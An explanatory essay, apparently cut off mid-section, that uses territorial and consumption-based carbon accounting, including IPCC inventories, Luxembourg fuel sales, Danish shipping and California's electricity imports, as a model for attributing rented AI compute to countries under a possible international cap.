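# Territorial and consumption-based carbon accounting as a model for attributing AI compute

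## Why is it hard to say which country a unit of AI compute belongs to?

Carbon accounting means measuring greenhouse gas emissions and attributing them to someone, which in international agreements is usually a country. Territorial accounting attributes an emission to the country where it occurs, while consumption-based accounting attributes it to the country whose final consumers use the goods or services that caused it. The two methods can give quite different totals for the same country, and governments and economists have debated them and several alternatives for more than thirty years.

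An international limit on computing power for artificial intelligence ("compute") would also need a rule for deciding which country each chip, or each hour of its use, counts against. Researchers have proposed agreements that would cap the AI chips a state may hold or the computation it may perform, but as of December 2026 no international compute cap with national accounts is in force. The way companies now build and rent compute makes such a rule difficult to set.

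### Chips, clusters and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of simple arithmetic operations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, though Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design their own AI chips. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so companies connect thousands of them into a cluster, a group of chips in a data centre that work together on a single job.

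A company that needs computation does not have to own the cluster that performs it. Customers of a cloud provider can rent the use of its chips over the internet from anywhere, as Tan explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Even leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute this way, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. But a developer still has to choose a "cloud region", a group of linked data centres in a particular area, to host the work, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a study of where cloud companies keep their GPUs. Rented computation therefore happens in a definite place, but that place may have very little to do with who owns the chips or who asked for the result.

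It matters a good deal whether a cap limits capacity or use. Capacity is a stock: the number of chips a country has, or the operations per second those chips could perform. Use is a flow: the total operations they actually perform over some period. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, gives the units as floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) for the amount of compute used, and floating point operations per second for performance. The two are connected by

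operations performed = peak rate × share of the peak achieved × running time.

A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second that runs for a day (86,400 seconds) at 40% of its peak performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. When the chip is off, its use is zero but its capacity is unchanged. A cap on capacity is a bit like a limit on the size of a country's power stations, and a cap on use is like a limit on their emissions.

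Counting chips is misleading because they differ greatly in speed. The common solution is to convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's highest rated speed in 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic, so a chip rated at twice the H100's speed counts as two. This method is convenient but rough. Epoch's researchers warn that the ratings do not fully match performance on real work, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note more generally that a chip or system that excels at one kind of task may do much worse at another.

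The count also depends on when a chip is included. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. If they start operating one quarter after sale, about 16 million were running at that date; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Two estimates based on the same sales data could therefore differ by 8 million units, depending on whether they count chips at sale or two quarters later, even before assigning any to a country.

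### One cluster, four states

Nscale, a British cloud company, has a data centre in Glomfjord, a village on the coast of northern Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement that finances 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips there. The agreement also names a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring, a Singapore firm. The Financial Times, as cited by Dina, reports that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and used the site to access Nvidia chips it could not buy in China.

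At least four states have some connection to those chips that a treaty could latch on to.

| Candidate | What it means | At Glomfjord |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Where the cluster stands | Norway |
| Operator state | Where its owner or operator has its base | United Kingdom |
| User state | Where its renter has its base | China (or Singapore) |
| Supplier state | Where the chips' designer or maker has its base | United States (or Taiwan) |

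Each of these answers has some basis. The cluster sits on Norwegian land and uses Norwegian electricity. A British company decides who may rent it. ByteDance uses the computation for its own purposes, and the cluster depends on Nvidia's chips.

Two of the rows need a qualification. Spring is based in Singapore but its parent is in China, so "the renter's country" depends on how far up the chain of ownership one looks. US export regulators now look to the top of the chain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule the responsible bureau, BIS (2026), issued in November covers customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The supplier's country is also unclear, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on the Dutch firm ASML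 for the most advanced machines it uses.

The chain can be even longer at the user's end. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud and sells access to them. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue from that compute but does not control its operation. Epoch AI calls it debatable whether the compute should count as OpenAI's, and including it might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter. The businesses and people who send requests to the models may be anywhere. These "ultimate users" are much harder to identify than a renter, who is party to a contract.

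### How far hosting, ownership and use diverge

The 2,304 chips at Glomfjord are a tiny share of a world total in the millions, but similar arrangements exist elsewhere. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used around 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. By October 2026 the scale had grown. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays a Financial Times report that Tencent would rent 100,000 chips in data centres that the US company Oracle runs outside China. *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (Hindustan Times, 1 December 2026) adds that ByteDance also uses Nscale's facilities in Iceland.

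Who has the world's compute depends on which of the four states one asks about. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The United States therefore hosts about half the total and China more than a fifth. Epoch AI finds that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%.

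These two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the gigawatts cover data centres of every kind and the ownership shares cover only AI chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measure of the gap between host and operator, using 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of total investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US-operated share of investment value was 56%. The data come from public announcements and stop in the third quarter of 2024, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if US companies operate anything close to half of the capacity outside the United States, counting by host and counting by operator would give very different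 totals for many countries.

Use is the least known of the three. Epoch AI's 5% figure for China leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound this missing amount. For the upper bound, King started from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business and the compute that US frontier labs use. After some further deductions, about 9 million were left that somebody could rent. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate, and that even this would add over 60% to China's compute. At the upper bound, an account by user would give China roughly ten times as much compute as an account by owner.

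### What a national account is for

No government controls all of the world's compute, so each can promise only to limit its own. A global cap that works through states therefore needs an allowance for each state and a record of the compute that counts against it. Other states can then check whether a government kept its promise, and a government close to its allowance has a reason to act.

The choice of which country to count compute against also decides whose allowance it uses. If Glomfjord counts against Norway, the Norwegian government has to fit a Chinese company's work inside Norway's allowance, and may well prefer to keep that room for Norwegian firms. If it counts against China, Norway can host as many clusters as it likes, provided its tenants' governments have room in their own allowances.

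Governments have kept national accounts of this sort for greenhouse gases since the 1990s. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) requires its members to report their emissions in national inventories. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries took on binding limits, and the inventories showed whether they had met them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced these negotiated limits with targets that each country sets for itself, but it kept the reporting requirement and extended it in a common form to rich and poor countries.

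The negotiators of these treaties faced a problem much like the one at Glomfjord. A steelworks may stand in one country, belong to a company from another, sell its steel to car makers in a third and burn coal from a fourth. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so physics cannot determine which of the four countries should be held responsible. Assigning responsibility requires a convention, and some conventions work better than others.

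### Four tests for a rule

An attribution rule assigns each state a share of a given unit of compute, from none to all of it. Across all states, the shares should add up to exactly one. If they add up to less, some compute escapes the cap. If they add up to more, the national accounts add up to more than the world total. Avoiding these two errors gives the first two tests. The other two concern the position of the state that has to answer for the unit.

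Some compute may not appear in any country's account, and smuggled chips are the obvious example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total compute. A rule can easily assign these chips to China, but their holders are unlikely to report them. The rule itself can also leave gaps. If states count only use, and attribute it only to the renter, idle chips appear in no country's account until someone uses them.

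Countries that use different attribution rules can count the same compute twice. If Norway counted the chips on its soil while Britain counted the chips its companies run, the 2,304 chips at Glomfjord would appear as 4,608 in the combined total. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments may claim legal authority over the same data centre at once. Such overlap is familiar in law, but in a set of accounts it is an error. The error becomes dangerous when it affects reductions. Two states that both take credit for closing the same cluster could each use the credit to open a new one, and the world total would rise.

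A state may struggle to measure the compute it is responsible for, because cloud companies guard the relevant numbers closely. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none was willing or able to say how many GPUs were in any region. An OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, sets out a way to track compute by physical location using publicly available data about cloud regions. Operators can also be hard to identify, and Richardson and colleagues could identify none for 53% of their projects. Users are probably even harder to identify. Tan lists ways a renter can hide, including using shell companies and splitting one large job across several clusters. At Glomfjord, neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus for Nscale's stock market listing mentions ByteDance, and the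 connection was made only through newspaper reporting.

International law gives states more than one basis for trying to control AI compute. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, and under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. But a legal claim is not the same as control, as Richardson and colleagues stress. Control depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think the state hosting the machines is generally better placed, because a government that tries to enforce its laws on machines abroad faces practical difficulties and objections from other states. Even so, each of the four states involved at Glomfjord has a different means of control. Norway could in principle have the machines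 switched off, and Britain could order Nscale to drop a customer. China could tell ByteDance to stop renting, though the chips would then still be there for another customer to use. The United States had its best chance to exert control before the chips left the supplier.

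## Why do UN climate inventories count emissions by territory?

Under the UN climate treaties, emissions from a steelworks count toward the total of the country where it stands, whoever owns it and wherever the steel goes. The rule comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science and writes the methods for national inventories. According to *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), a chapter of the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, an inventory should include emissions and removals within national territory and in "offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". Removals are mostly carbon dioxide that forests and soils absorb, and the offshore clause covers sources such as oil platforms.

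### How a country builds its inventory

No country measures most of its emissions directly. Inventory compilers estimate them from two kinds of number. Activity data record how much of something happened in a year; the IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) gives energy use, metal production and fertiliser use as examples. An emission factor is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases. The national total is then

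emissions = sum over all sources of (activity data × emission factor).

Burning 1,000 tonnes of diesel releases about 3,190 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because the fuel contains about 43 terajoules of energy and the IPCC's default factor for diesel is 74.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. Inventory compilers repeat this kind of calculation for energy, industrial processes, agriculture and land use, and waste. They convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents according to their warming effect, counting a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

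*Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* (Chen and Brauch, 2021) describes the three levels of detail that the guidelines offer. Tier 1 uses the IPCC's simplest method and default factors, Tier 2 uses factors specific to the country, and Tier 3 adds data on particular technologies and equipment. A country can use different tiers for different activities. Germany uses Tier 3 for air transport, with the mileage of each aircraft type, but Tier 1 for oil exploration because it lacks suitable measurements for individual wells.

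Inventories under the Paris Agreement must use methods that the IPCC has accepted. Countries fill in common tables and explain their methods in an accompanying document. If a country has not estimated a source, it enters "NE". If a figure would reveal confidential information, the country can merge it into a larger category and enter "C".

Teams of experts then review the reports. In years when a full report is not due, the secretariat of the climate convention does a simplified review of the inventory, such as the review of Luxembourg's that the UNFCCC (2025) published in July 2025. The Paris Agreement requires reviews to be non-punitive. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that under the stricter Kyoto Protocol, if reviewers could not agree with a country's estimate, an adjustment procedure produced a deliberately conservative one, so that the country could not gain from understating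 its emissions.

### Where the rule departs from territory

The IPCC says its definitions follow the area under national jurisdiction "with a few pragmatic deviations", though there are more of these than one might expect.

| Source of emissions | Country it counts against |
|---|---|
| Power stations, factories, farms | Country where the emission occurs |
| Road vehicles | Country where the driver or haulier buys the fuel |
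| Coastal and deep-sea fishing | Country that supplies the fuel |
| Ships and aircraft on international journeys | None; countries report the fuel separately |
| Military operations under the UN Charter | None; countries report them separately |
| Leaks from pipelines | Each country for the stretch on its territory |
| Leaks of carbon dioxide from underground storage | Country of the injection point, even if the gas crosses a border |
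| Nitrous oxide that forms from drifting nitrogen pollution | Country that emitted the pollution |

The territorial rule also covers electricity, so a power station's emissions count toward the country where it burns the fuel, even if the power is exported. The main gap is fuel for international ships and aircraft, which national totals exclude because governments could not agree on which country should count it.

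Inventories count emissions from road vehicles and fishing boats where the fuel is sold, rather than where it is burned. According to Umhvørvisstovan (2026), the environment agency of the Faroe Islands, the Faroese inventory includes fuel that foreign fishing boats buy in the Faroes but excludes fuel that Faroese boats buy abroad. The agency calls this the territorial principle, although much of the fuel presumably burns far out at sea.

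For storage leaks and nitrogen pollution, inventories instead assign emissions to the country that caused them, even when the gas enters the air elsewhere.

These exceptions need not cause double counting if every country applies the same ones. National territories do not overlap, and each litre of diesel has only one final sale. If Luxembourg counted the fuel it sold while Belgium counted the kilometres people drove on Belgian roads, some litres would appear in both inventories.

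### Luxembourg's foreign drivers

Luxembourg borders Belgium, France and Germany, and many residents of those countries buy its cheap fuel. If a French commuter buys 50 litres of diesel there and burns it all on French roads, about 134 kilograms of carbon dioxide go into Luxembourg's inventory and none into France's.

Counting emissions by territory has a large effect on Luxembourg, which has fewer than a million people. According to Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, the country emits 13 tonnes per head a year against an EU average of eight, and the difference is largely due to fuel sales to non-residents. *Luxembourg 2026* (2026), a review by the International Energy Agency, finds that transport produces 53% of the country's emissions and attributes that share to people who cross the border.

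Luxembourg's emissions total depends heavily on fuel sold at the pump. Transport made up about half of the total in 2025, according to the government's provisional figures. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg's greenhouse gas emissions drop by 3.5% in 2025* (2026) gives 6.43 million tonnes for everything outside the EU ETS, the EU's emissions trading system, which covers large industrial sites. Transport was 57.4% of that, or about 3.7 million tonnes. Sites in the trading system emitted another 0.97 million tonnes, bringing the total to 7.4 million.

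Luxembourg finished the year 133,000 tonnes under its budget for the sectors outside the emissions trading system. Transport was 12.6%, or roughly 530,000 tonnes, below its allocation. Buildings were 25.9% above theirs, and all the sectors other than transport were together about 400,000 tonnes over. The country met its budget because drivers bought less fuel there. Some of them may have switched to electric cars or driven less. Others may have filled up in their own countries instead, which lowers Luxembourg's total and raises a neighbour's without any benefit to the climate. Luxembourg's sector totals are the same in either case.

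### Denmark's ships and the residence principle

Governments keep a second set of emission accounts that matches their economic statistics. Eurostat's *Greenhouse gas emission accounts* (2026) follow the residence principle, which assigns emissions to the country where the company causing them is based. National accounts treat output the same way, so economists can divide an industry's emissions by its value added or hours worked and know that both numbers cover the same companies.

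Statistics Denmark's *Energy and air emission accounts* define a resident company as one with a centre of economic interest in the country for more than a year, including branches and subsidiaries of foreign companies. Residence therefore doesn't depend on who ultimately owns the company, and a Danish group's factory in Poland is a Polish resident. The residence principle and the territorial rule will usually assign emissions to the same country for anything that stays in one place, such as a data centre that a foreign cloud company runs through a local subsidiary.

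International transport creates a gap between the emissions from a country's territory and those from its economy, and the gap is large in Denmark, which has many ships. Statistics Denmark's *Emissionsregnskab 2023* (2024) gives preliminary 2023 totals of 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from Danish territory and 80 million from the Danish economy. The other 40 million came from Danish transport companies operating abroad. For carbon dioxide alone, the economy's total is more than twice the territorial total, which Eurostat attributes to a single very large shipping company that buys most of its fuel outside Denmark. The pattern continued in the Danish energy accounts for 2025, *Energiregnskab for Danmark 2025* (2026), where fuel that transport companies bought abroad made up 49% of the economy's gross energy use.

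Statistics Denmark's *Bridge table (CO2-equivalents) by bridging items and type of emission* (2025) connects the two totals:

territorial emissions = emissions of the Danish economy − emissions of Danish ships, aircraft and vehicles abroad − other differences in transport and cross-border trade.

The totals are compatible, but they can support different conclusions. According to Statistics Denmark's *Climate* page, whether Danish emissions have fallen since 1990 depends on whether one includes transport companies' operations abroad. Denmark's legal target, a 70% cut between 1990 and 2030, uses the territorial figure. Ireland also publishes both figures, and the Central Statistics Office's *Environmental Accounts Air Emissions 2024* notes that the territorial one is used to judge whether the country has met its binding targets.

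Luxembourg has some of the highest emissions per head in the EU under either rule, but for different reasons. The inventory includes the foreign drivers' fuel. In Eurostat's accounts, the main cause is global freight companies based in the country.

### How well the reasons for the rule hold up

The usual argument for counting emissions by territory is practical. The IPCC designed its definitions so that any country could apply them, and fuel statistics already exist because governments tax fuel and track their energy supply for reasons unrelated to climate. Luxembourg could publish an estimate for 2025 by the end of July 2026 because its statistics office had a provisional energy balance. The argument is good for fuel, which produces most of the world's carbon dioxide, but weaker for farming, which produces a third of Denmark's territorial emissions. The IPCC gives the example of nitrous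 oxide from soils, which can vary with the weather from year to year in ways that a fixed emission factor misses.

The availability of data also explains the exception for road fuel better than any principle about territory does. Sales records show where drivers bought fuel but not where they burned it. Climate inventories could use existing statistics from fuel taxes and energy balances. AI compute has no equivalent, so a territorial compute account would have to start by creating its own statistics.

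Another argument is that a state can regulate what it counts. A government can tax or shut down a coal plant on its own soil, but not one abroad. Luxembourg is a harder case because its government has little say over what car a Belgian drives, though it can regulate the sale of fuel. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg to join new EU emissions trading system from 2028* (2026) reports that the EU's planned carbon price on fuel will apply there to about 20 companies, which since 2025 have had to declare how much they put on the market. These companies are much easier to supervise than the drivers of three neighbouring countries. But if Luxembourg alone made fuel more expensive, some sales would move across the border, so the state has much more control over its own total than over the emissions themselves.

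Territorial accounting also spares a government from needing other countries' data. To compile Denmark's residence accounts, by contrast, Statistics Denmark has to find out how much fuel Danish ships and lorries bought worldwide. When it revised its energy accounts back to 2005, the largest changes concerned that fuel. Its figures for the emissions behind Danish consumption need even more foreign information, including a model of the world economy, and it still labels them experimental. The territorial inventory avoids both problems. But no other government keeps a matching entry that might expose a mistake, so much of the checking falls to the reviewers.

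### Same guidelines, different numbers

Honest compilers can still produce different estimates. Chen and Brauch compared the inventories of Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, which all follow the IPCC guidelines, and found that the countries chose different methods, emission factors and even gases to report for a given source. In a case study of German iron and steel, they applied several permitted methods to the same categories and got significantly different emissions estimates.

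Errors in inventories can have mundane causes. Many of the IPCC's default factors rest on data from the early 1990s, from the mostly rich countries that then belonged to the OECD. Countries also measure the energy content of fuel differently. Japan and the United States use the gross figure, while Australia and Germany use the net one, which leaves out the heat needed to vaporise water. Net values are about 5% lower for coal and oil and about 10% lower for most gas, so a compiler who multiplies a gross quantity by a net factor will be wrong by about that much.

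Analysts can also calculate a country's fuel emissions in two ways, from its energy supply and from surveys of what each sector burned. For the United States, which has excellent data, the supply method gave a total only 1.6% lower than the survey method in 2018. Its result was 3.4% lower for petroleum and 1.7% lower for coal, but 0.4% higher for natural gas.

Chen and Brauch want the IPCC to set out a best practice for each category to make inventories easier to compare. The IPCC has tended to put accuracy first, and it recommends a national method over its own defaults where the national one is better and the country documents it. Accuracy and comparability are hard to combine because a single method would fit some countries badly.

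How much an undercount matters depends on the kind of commitment a country has made. If an inventory is 10% too low in both 1990 and 2030, the percentage cut between those years is still correct. The IPCC therefore asks countries to use the same method for every year as far as possible, and to recalculate old figures when the method changes. Under a fixed limit, however, a country allowed 100 million tonnes could emit 111 million and appear to comply if its inventory were 10% too low. A compute cap expressed as a number of H100-equivalents would also be a fixed limit.

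## Who answers for electricity generated in one country and used in another?

Electricity is the item in a climate inventory most like rented compute. A power station in one country burns the fuel, and a customer in another uses the power almost at once, because grids store very little of it. Rented computation also happens in one place for a customer somewhere else, and both can cross a border without inspection by a customs officer.

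Governments considered an alternative to the territorial rule for electricity in 1996, and California later tried something close to it.

### The choice in 1996

In June 1996 the climate convention's secretariat wrote an options paper, UNFCCC (1996), for SBSTA, the convention's standing body for scientific and technical advice. The paper describes an already substantial trade in electricity among Western European countries, which exchanged about 137 terawatt-hours in 1993, or 7% of what they generated. Norway got more than 99% of its electricity from hydropower, while Denmark relied heavily on coal. Norway and Sweden exported power in wet years and imported it in dry, cold ones, so a shortage of rain in Norway could raise emissions in Denmark.

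The secretariat saw no obvious way for an importing country to calculate the emissions by itself. Power arrives over a cable with no sign of which plant produced it, so the importer needs the exporter's data. A government that had to count the compute its companies rent abroad would similarly need records from the operator or the host state.

That left two options. Under the "generator option", the country that generates the power counts all the emissions. Under the "bilateral agreement option", the importer adds the emissions to its inventory and the exporter subtracts the same amount. Suppose a Danish coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and exports a million megawatt-hours to Norway. The 900,000 tonnes count towards Denmark's inventory under the generator option and Norway's under the bilateral agreement option.

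The generator option was practical because industrialised countries already collected the fuel data, the IPCC already had a method, and no country had to negotiate with a neighbour. But the consuming country answered for none of the emissions, and the exporter might find its own target harder to meet. The bilateral option made the consuming country responsible and would have let countries pursue a joint target openly, but no method for it existed. Governments would have had to decide whether to do the calculation for every trade or once a year, who should answer for power lost in transmission, and how to treat trades among more than two countries.

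They would also have had to agree on which plants the exports came from. An exporter might get 70% of its power from nuclear plants, which run constantly, and 30% from coal plants, which it turns up when foreign demand rises. Its average would be 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but the extra power it exports would come from coal at 0.9. Using the average would understate the exported emissions by more than two thirds. The secretariat pointed out that the combined total would still be right if both countries used the same figure, because an error would only move tonnes from one account to the other.

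The generator option prevailed, so electricity follows the same territorial rule as most other sources.

### California charges the importer

In 2006 California passed a law to cut its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The law required the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), to count emissions from imported electricity. *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector* (Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2013) reports that imports supplied about a third of the state's power in 2008 but caused half of its power-sector emissions. Legislators also feared carbon leakage, since a cap on Californian plants alone would encourage utilities to buy more power from plants outside the state.

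California has no authority over power plants in other states, so CARB holds the "first deliverer" responsible, meaning the company that first puts the power on California's grid. This is the plant's operator for power generated in the state, and the importing trader or utility for power generated elsewhere. Since 2013, each first deliverer has had to hand over permits matching the emissions from generating that power, though it can use offset credits in place of some permits.

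An importer can use a particular plant's emission rate if it documents that the plant was running during the relevant hour, that the importer had rights to the output, and that the importer scheduled an equal amount of power from the plant's area into California. These documents don't prove that the plant's own power reached California, because electricity spreads across the whole western grid along the paths of least resistance. The link between a plant and a distant customer exists mainly in contracts and schedules. Without the documents, the power counts as "unspecified" and gets a default rate of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about that of a fairly clean gas plant.

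The default rate creates an incentive for what Bushnell and colleagues call laundering. A western coal plant emits roughly 1.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If an importer sells its coal power to a trader and buys back the same quantity, it gives up its documented claim on the plant, so the power is counted at the default rate of 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Doing this with all the identified coal power that California imported in 2009 would have cut reported emissions by about 10 million tonnes.

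Resource shuffling can lower a state's reported emissions even when every label is accurate. Suppose a coal plant in Utah sells to Los Angeles while a dam in Washington sells the same amount to Seattle, and the two then swap customers. Los Angeles now reports hydropower, and Seattle buys the coal power. Both plants run as before, so total emissions don't change. If each contract covers a million megawatt-hours, however, California's reported emissions fall by 1.1 million tonnes.

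CARB first banned shuffling outright and required each company's responsible manager to attest, under penalty of perjury, that the company had not engaged in any scheme to claim reductions that were not real. In August 2012 a federal energy commissioner complained that CARB had prohibited shuffling without defining it, and CARB suspended enforcement for at least 18 months. It then listed 13 business practices that would not count as shuffling. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) describes the result as an exemption for a broad series of activities. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins thought shuffling was "virtually impossible to prevent", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's hunger for low-carbon power could hurt other states*.

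### How much of the reduction was real?

Bushnell and colleagues estimated the scale of the problem before the market had produced any data. They used 2007 records to model the western US grid, including 419 fossil-fuel generating units, and simulated how those units would have run under different caps. The table compares the cut each cap requires in the account with the cut in emissions across the whole western grid, in millions of tonnes.

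| What the cap covers | 15% target: required cut | 15% target: actual cut | 25% target: required cut | 25% target: actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian plants only | 6 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Californian plants and imports, default rate 0.428 | 16 | 0 | 27 | 3.0 |
| Californian plants and imports, default rate 1.0 | 16 | 0 | 27 | 1.8 |
| All western plants | 16 | 16 | 27 | 27 |

When the cap included imports, companies could meet the 15% target without any plant changing its output, and the permit price was zero. Raising the default emissions rate to about that of an efficient coal plant largely removed the reason for importers to hide the source of high-emission power. But they could instead import cleaner power that was already being generated and leave the high-emission power to buyers elsewhere.

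These results assume fairly strict rules. Californian utilities had to keep importing power from coal plants they owned or had long-term contracts with, and hydropower sales could not change. Without the requirement for contracted coal, the permit price in the 25% case with the high default rate fell from $49 to under $21. When imports from northwestern hydropower and similar sources could also rise by 10%, the price fell to zero.

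The model assumes perfect competition and a fixed set of power plants, so it leaves out the cost of renegotiating contracts and any new investment. Legal Planet's *UC Berkeley report demonstrates need for strict resource shuffling rules in cap-and-trade* (2013) supports strict rules but cautions against using the simulation to predict how the whole market would perform. It also notes the lack of error estimates. Their absence is a fair reason to ignore the difference between 1.8 and 3.0 million tonnes, but not the much larger difference between 3 and 27 million tonnes.

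Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, had data from the market's first four years. They defined leakage as

leakage rate = 1 − (fall in western emissions ÷ fall in emissions that California counts).

If increases elsewhere offset 100% of the fall in counted emissions, total emissions don't change, and above 100% they rise. A first simulation compared emissions with and without the carbon price. In 2013, the price reduced the emissions California counts by 12.9 million tonnes, but reduced emissions across the western grid by only about 0.7 million.

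They then compared western coal and gas plants with similar plants on the eastern and Texan grids, which California's market should barely affect. For the plant types that both methods could cover, the simulation gave leakage rates of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. The plant data gave ranges of 41% to 218% for 2013 and 17% to 177% for 2016. The low ends of those ranges could be explained by contracts being harder to rearrange than modelers assume. Coal plants in parts of the West also ran more than the simulation predicted, which is a sign of laundering.

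The plant data are weaker evidence than the ranges suggest. Lo Prete and colleagues included only the seasons and times of day when output moved in the direction expected from leakage, which biases the result toward finding leakage. They also had to rely on their simulation to estimate what import emissions would have been without the cap. Other policies and rapid growth in solar power changed the Californian market in the same years. The data are consistent with substantial shuffling, but they can't show how much took place.

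CARB maintains that it has found no resource shuffling. Its *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* (February 2020) reports that emissions from California's electricity fell 30% between 2013 and 2017, and that emissions in the rest of the West fell too. Two thirds of the coal capacity once under contract to California had closed. These closures are good, if limited, evidence against shuffling, because a closed plant cannot sell its power to someone else. The regional decline is weaker evidence. CARB itself partly credits cheaper gas and renewables, and western emissions could have fallen for those reasons while shuffling kept them higher than they would otherwise have been.

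CARB did find another kind of leakage in 2015, in a real-time power market whose design missed some of the emissions caused by exports to California. The grid operator changed the market's rules in 2018, but in 2026 CARB proposed further reporting changes to limit leakage through the operator's markets. SCE, a large Californian utility, asked CARB to leave a new day-ahead market out of one of the calculations until more data were available.

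### Two totals for the same electricity

Companies face a similar choice when they report "scope 2" emissions, which come from the power they buy. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards that has required two totals since 2015, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average emission rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses any contracts the company has, including certificates that entitle the buyer to claim a quantity of clean power.

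A data centre that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour has a location-based total of 40,000 tonnes. If the owner buys enough wind certificates to cover the year, the market-based total is zero, though the data centre draws the same power from the same grid.

Contract-based totals also undercount emissions if other customers keep using the grid average. Suppose a grid supplies a million megawatt-hours, half from wind and half from coal that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour. One company buys certificates for all the wind and reports zero emissions. If everyone else reports at the average of 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they count only 250,000 of the 500,000 tonnes emitted, because both groups have claimed the wind. Using a "residual mix", the emission rate for power nobody has claimed, corrects this. Here that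 rate is one tonne per megawatt-hour, so the other customers report the full 500,000 tonnes.

GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) proposes to tie contracts more closely to physical supply. Large users would have to match each certificate to consumption in the same hour, so a solar farm's midday output could no longer cover a data centre's use at night. The clean power would also have to come from the same market area, or from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. Where no residual mix existed, companies would have to use a fossil-fuel rate for unmatched power. As with a high default rate in California, a company would gain nothing from leaving its supply unidentified.

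The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, about 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Support for hourly matching was low. Many respondents argued that the market-based method describes what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company uses. Others thought only closer matching would make corporate demand pay for new clean plants. In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, do not expect another consultation before the second quarter of 2027.

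Some companies and standards bodies are moving to hourly accounting anyway. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that Google, one of the largest cloud owners, already tracks its clean power by the hour with time-stamped certificates. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

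A cap has to limit something physical, so the objection that contracts describe purchases doesn't help with one. That objection is reasonable for a company's record of what it bought.

### When new contracts are enough

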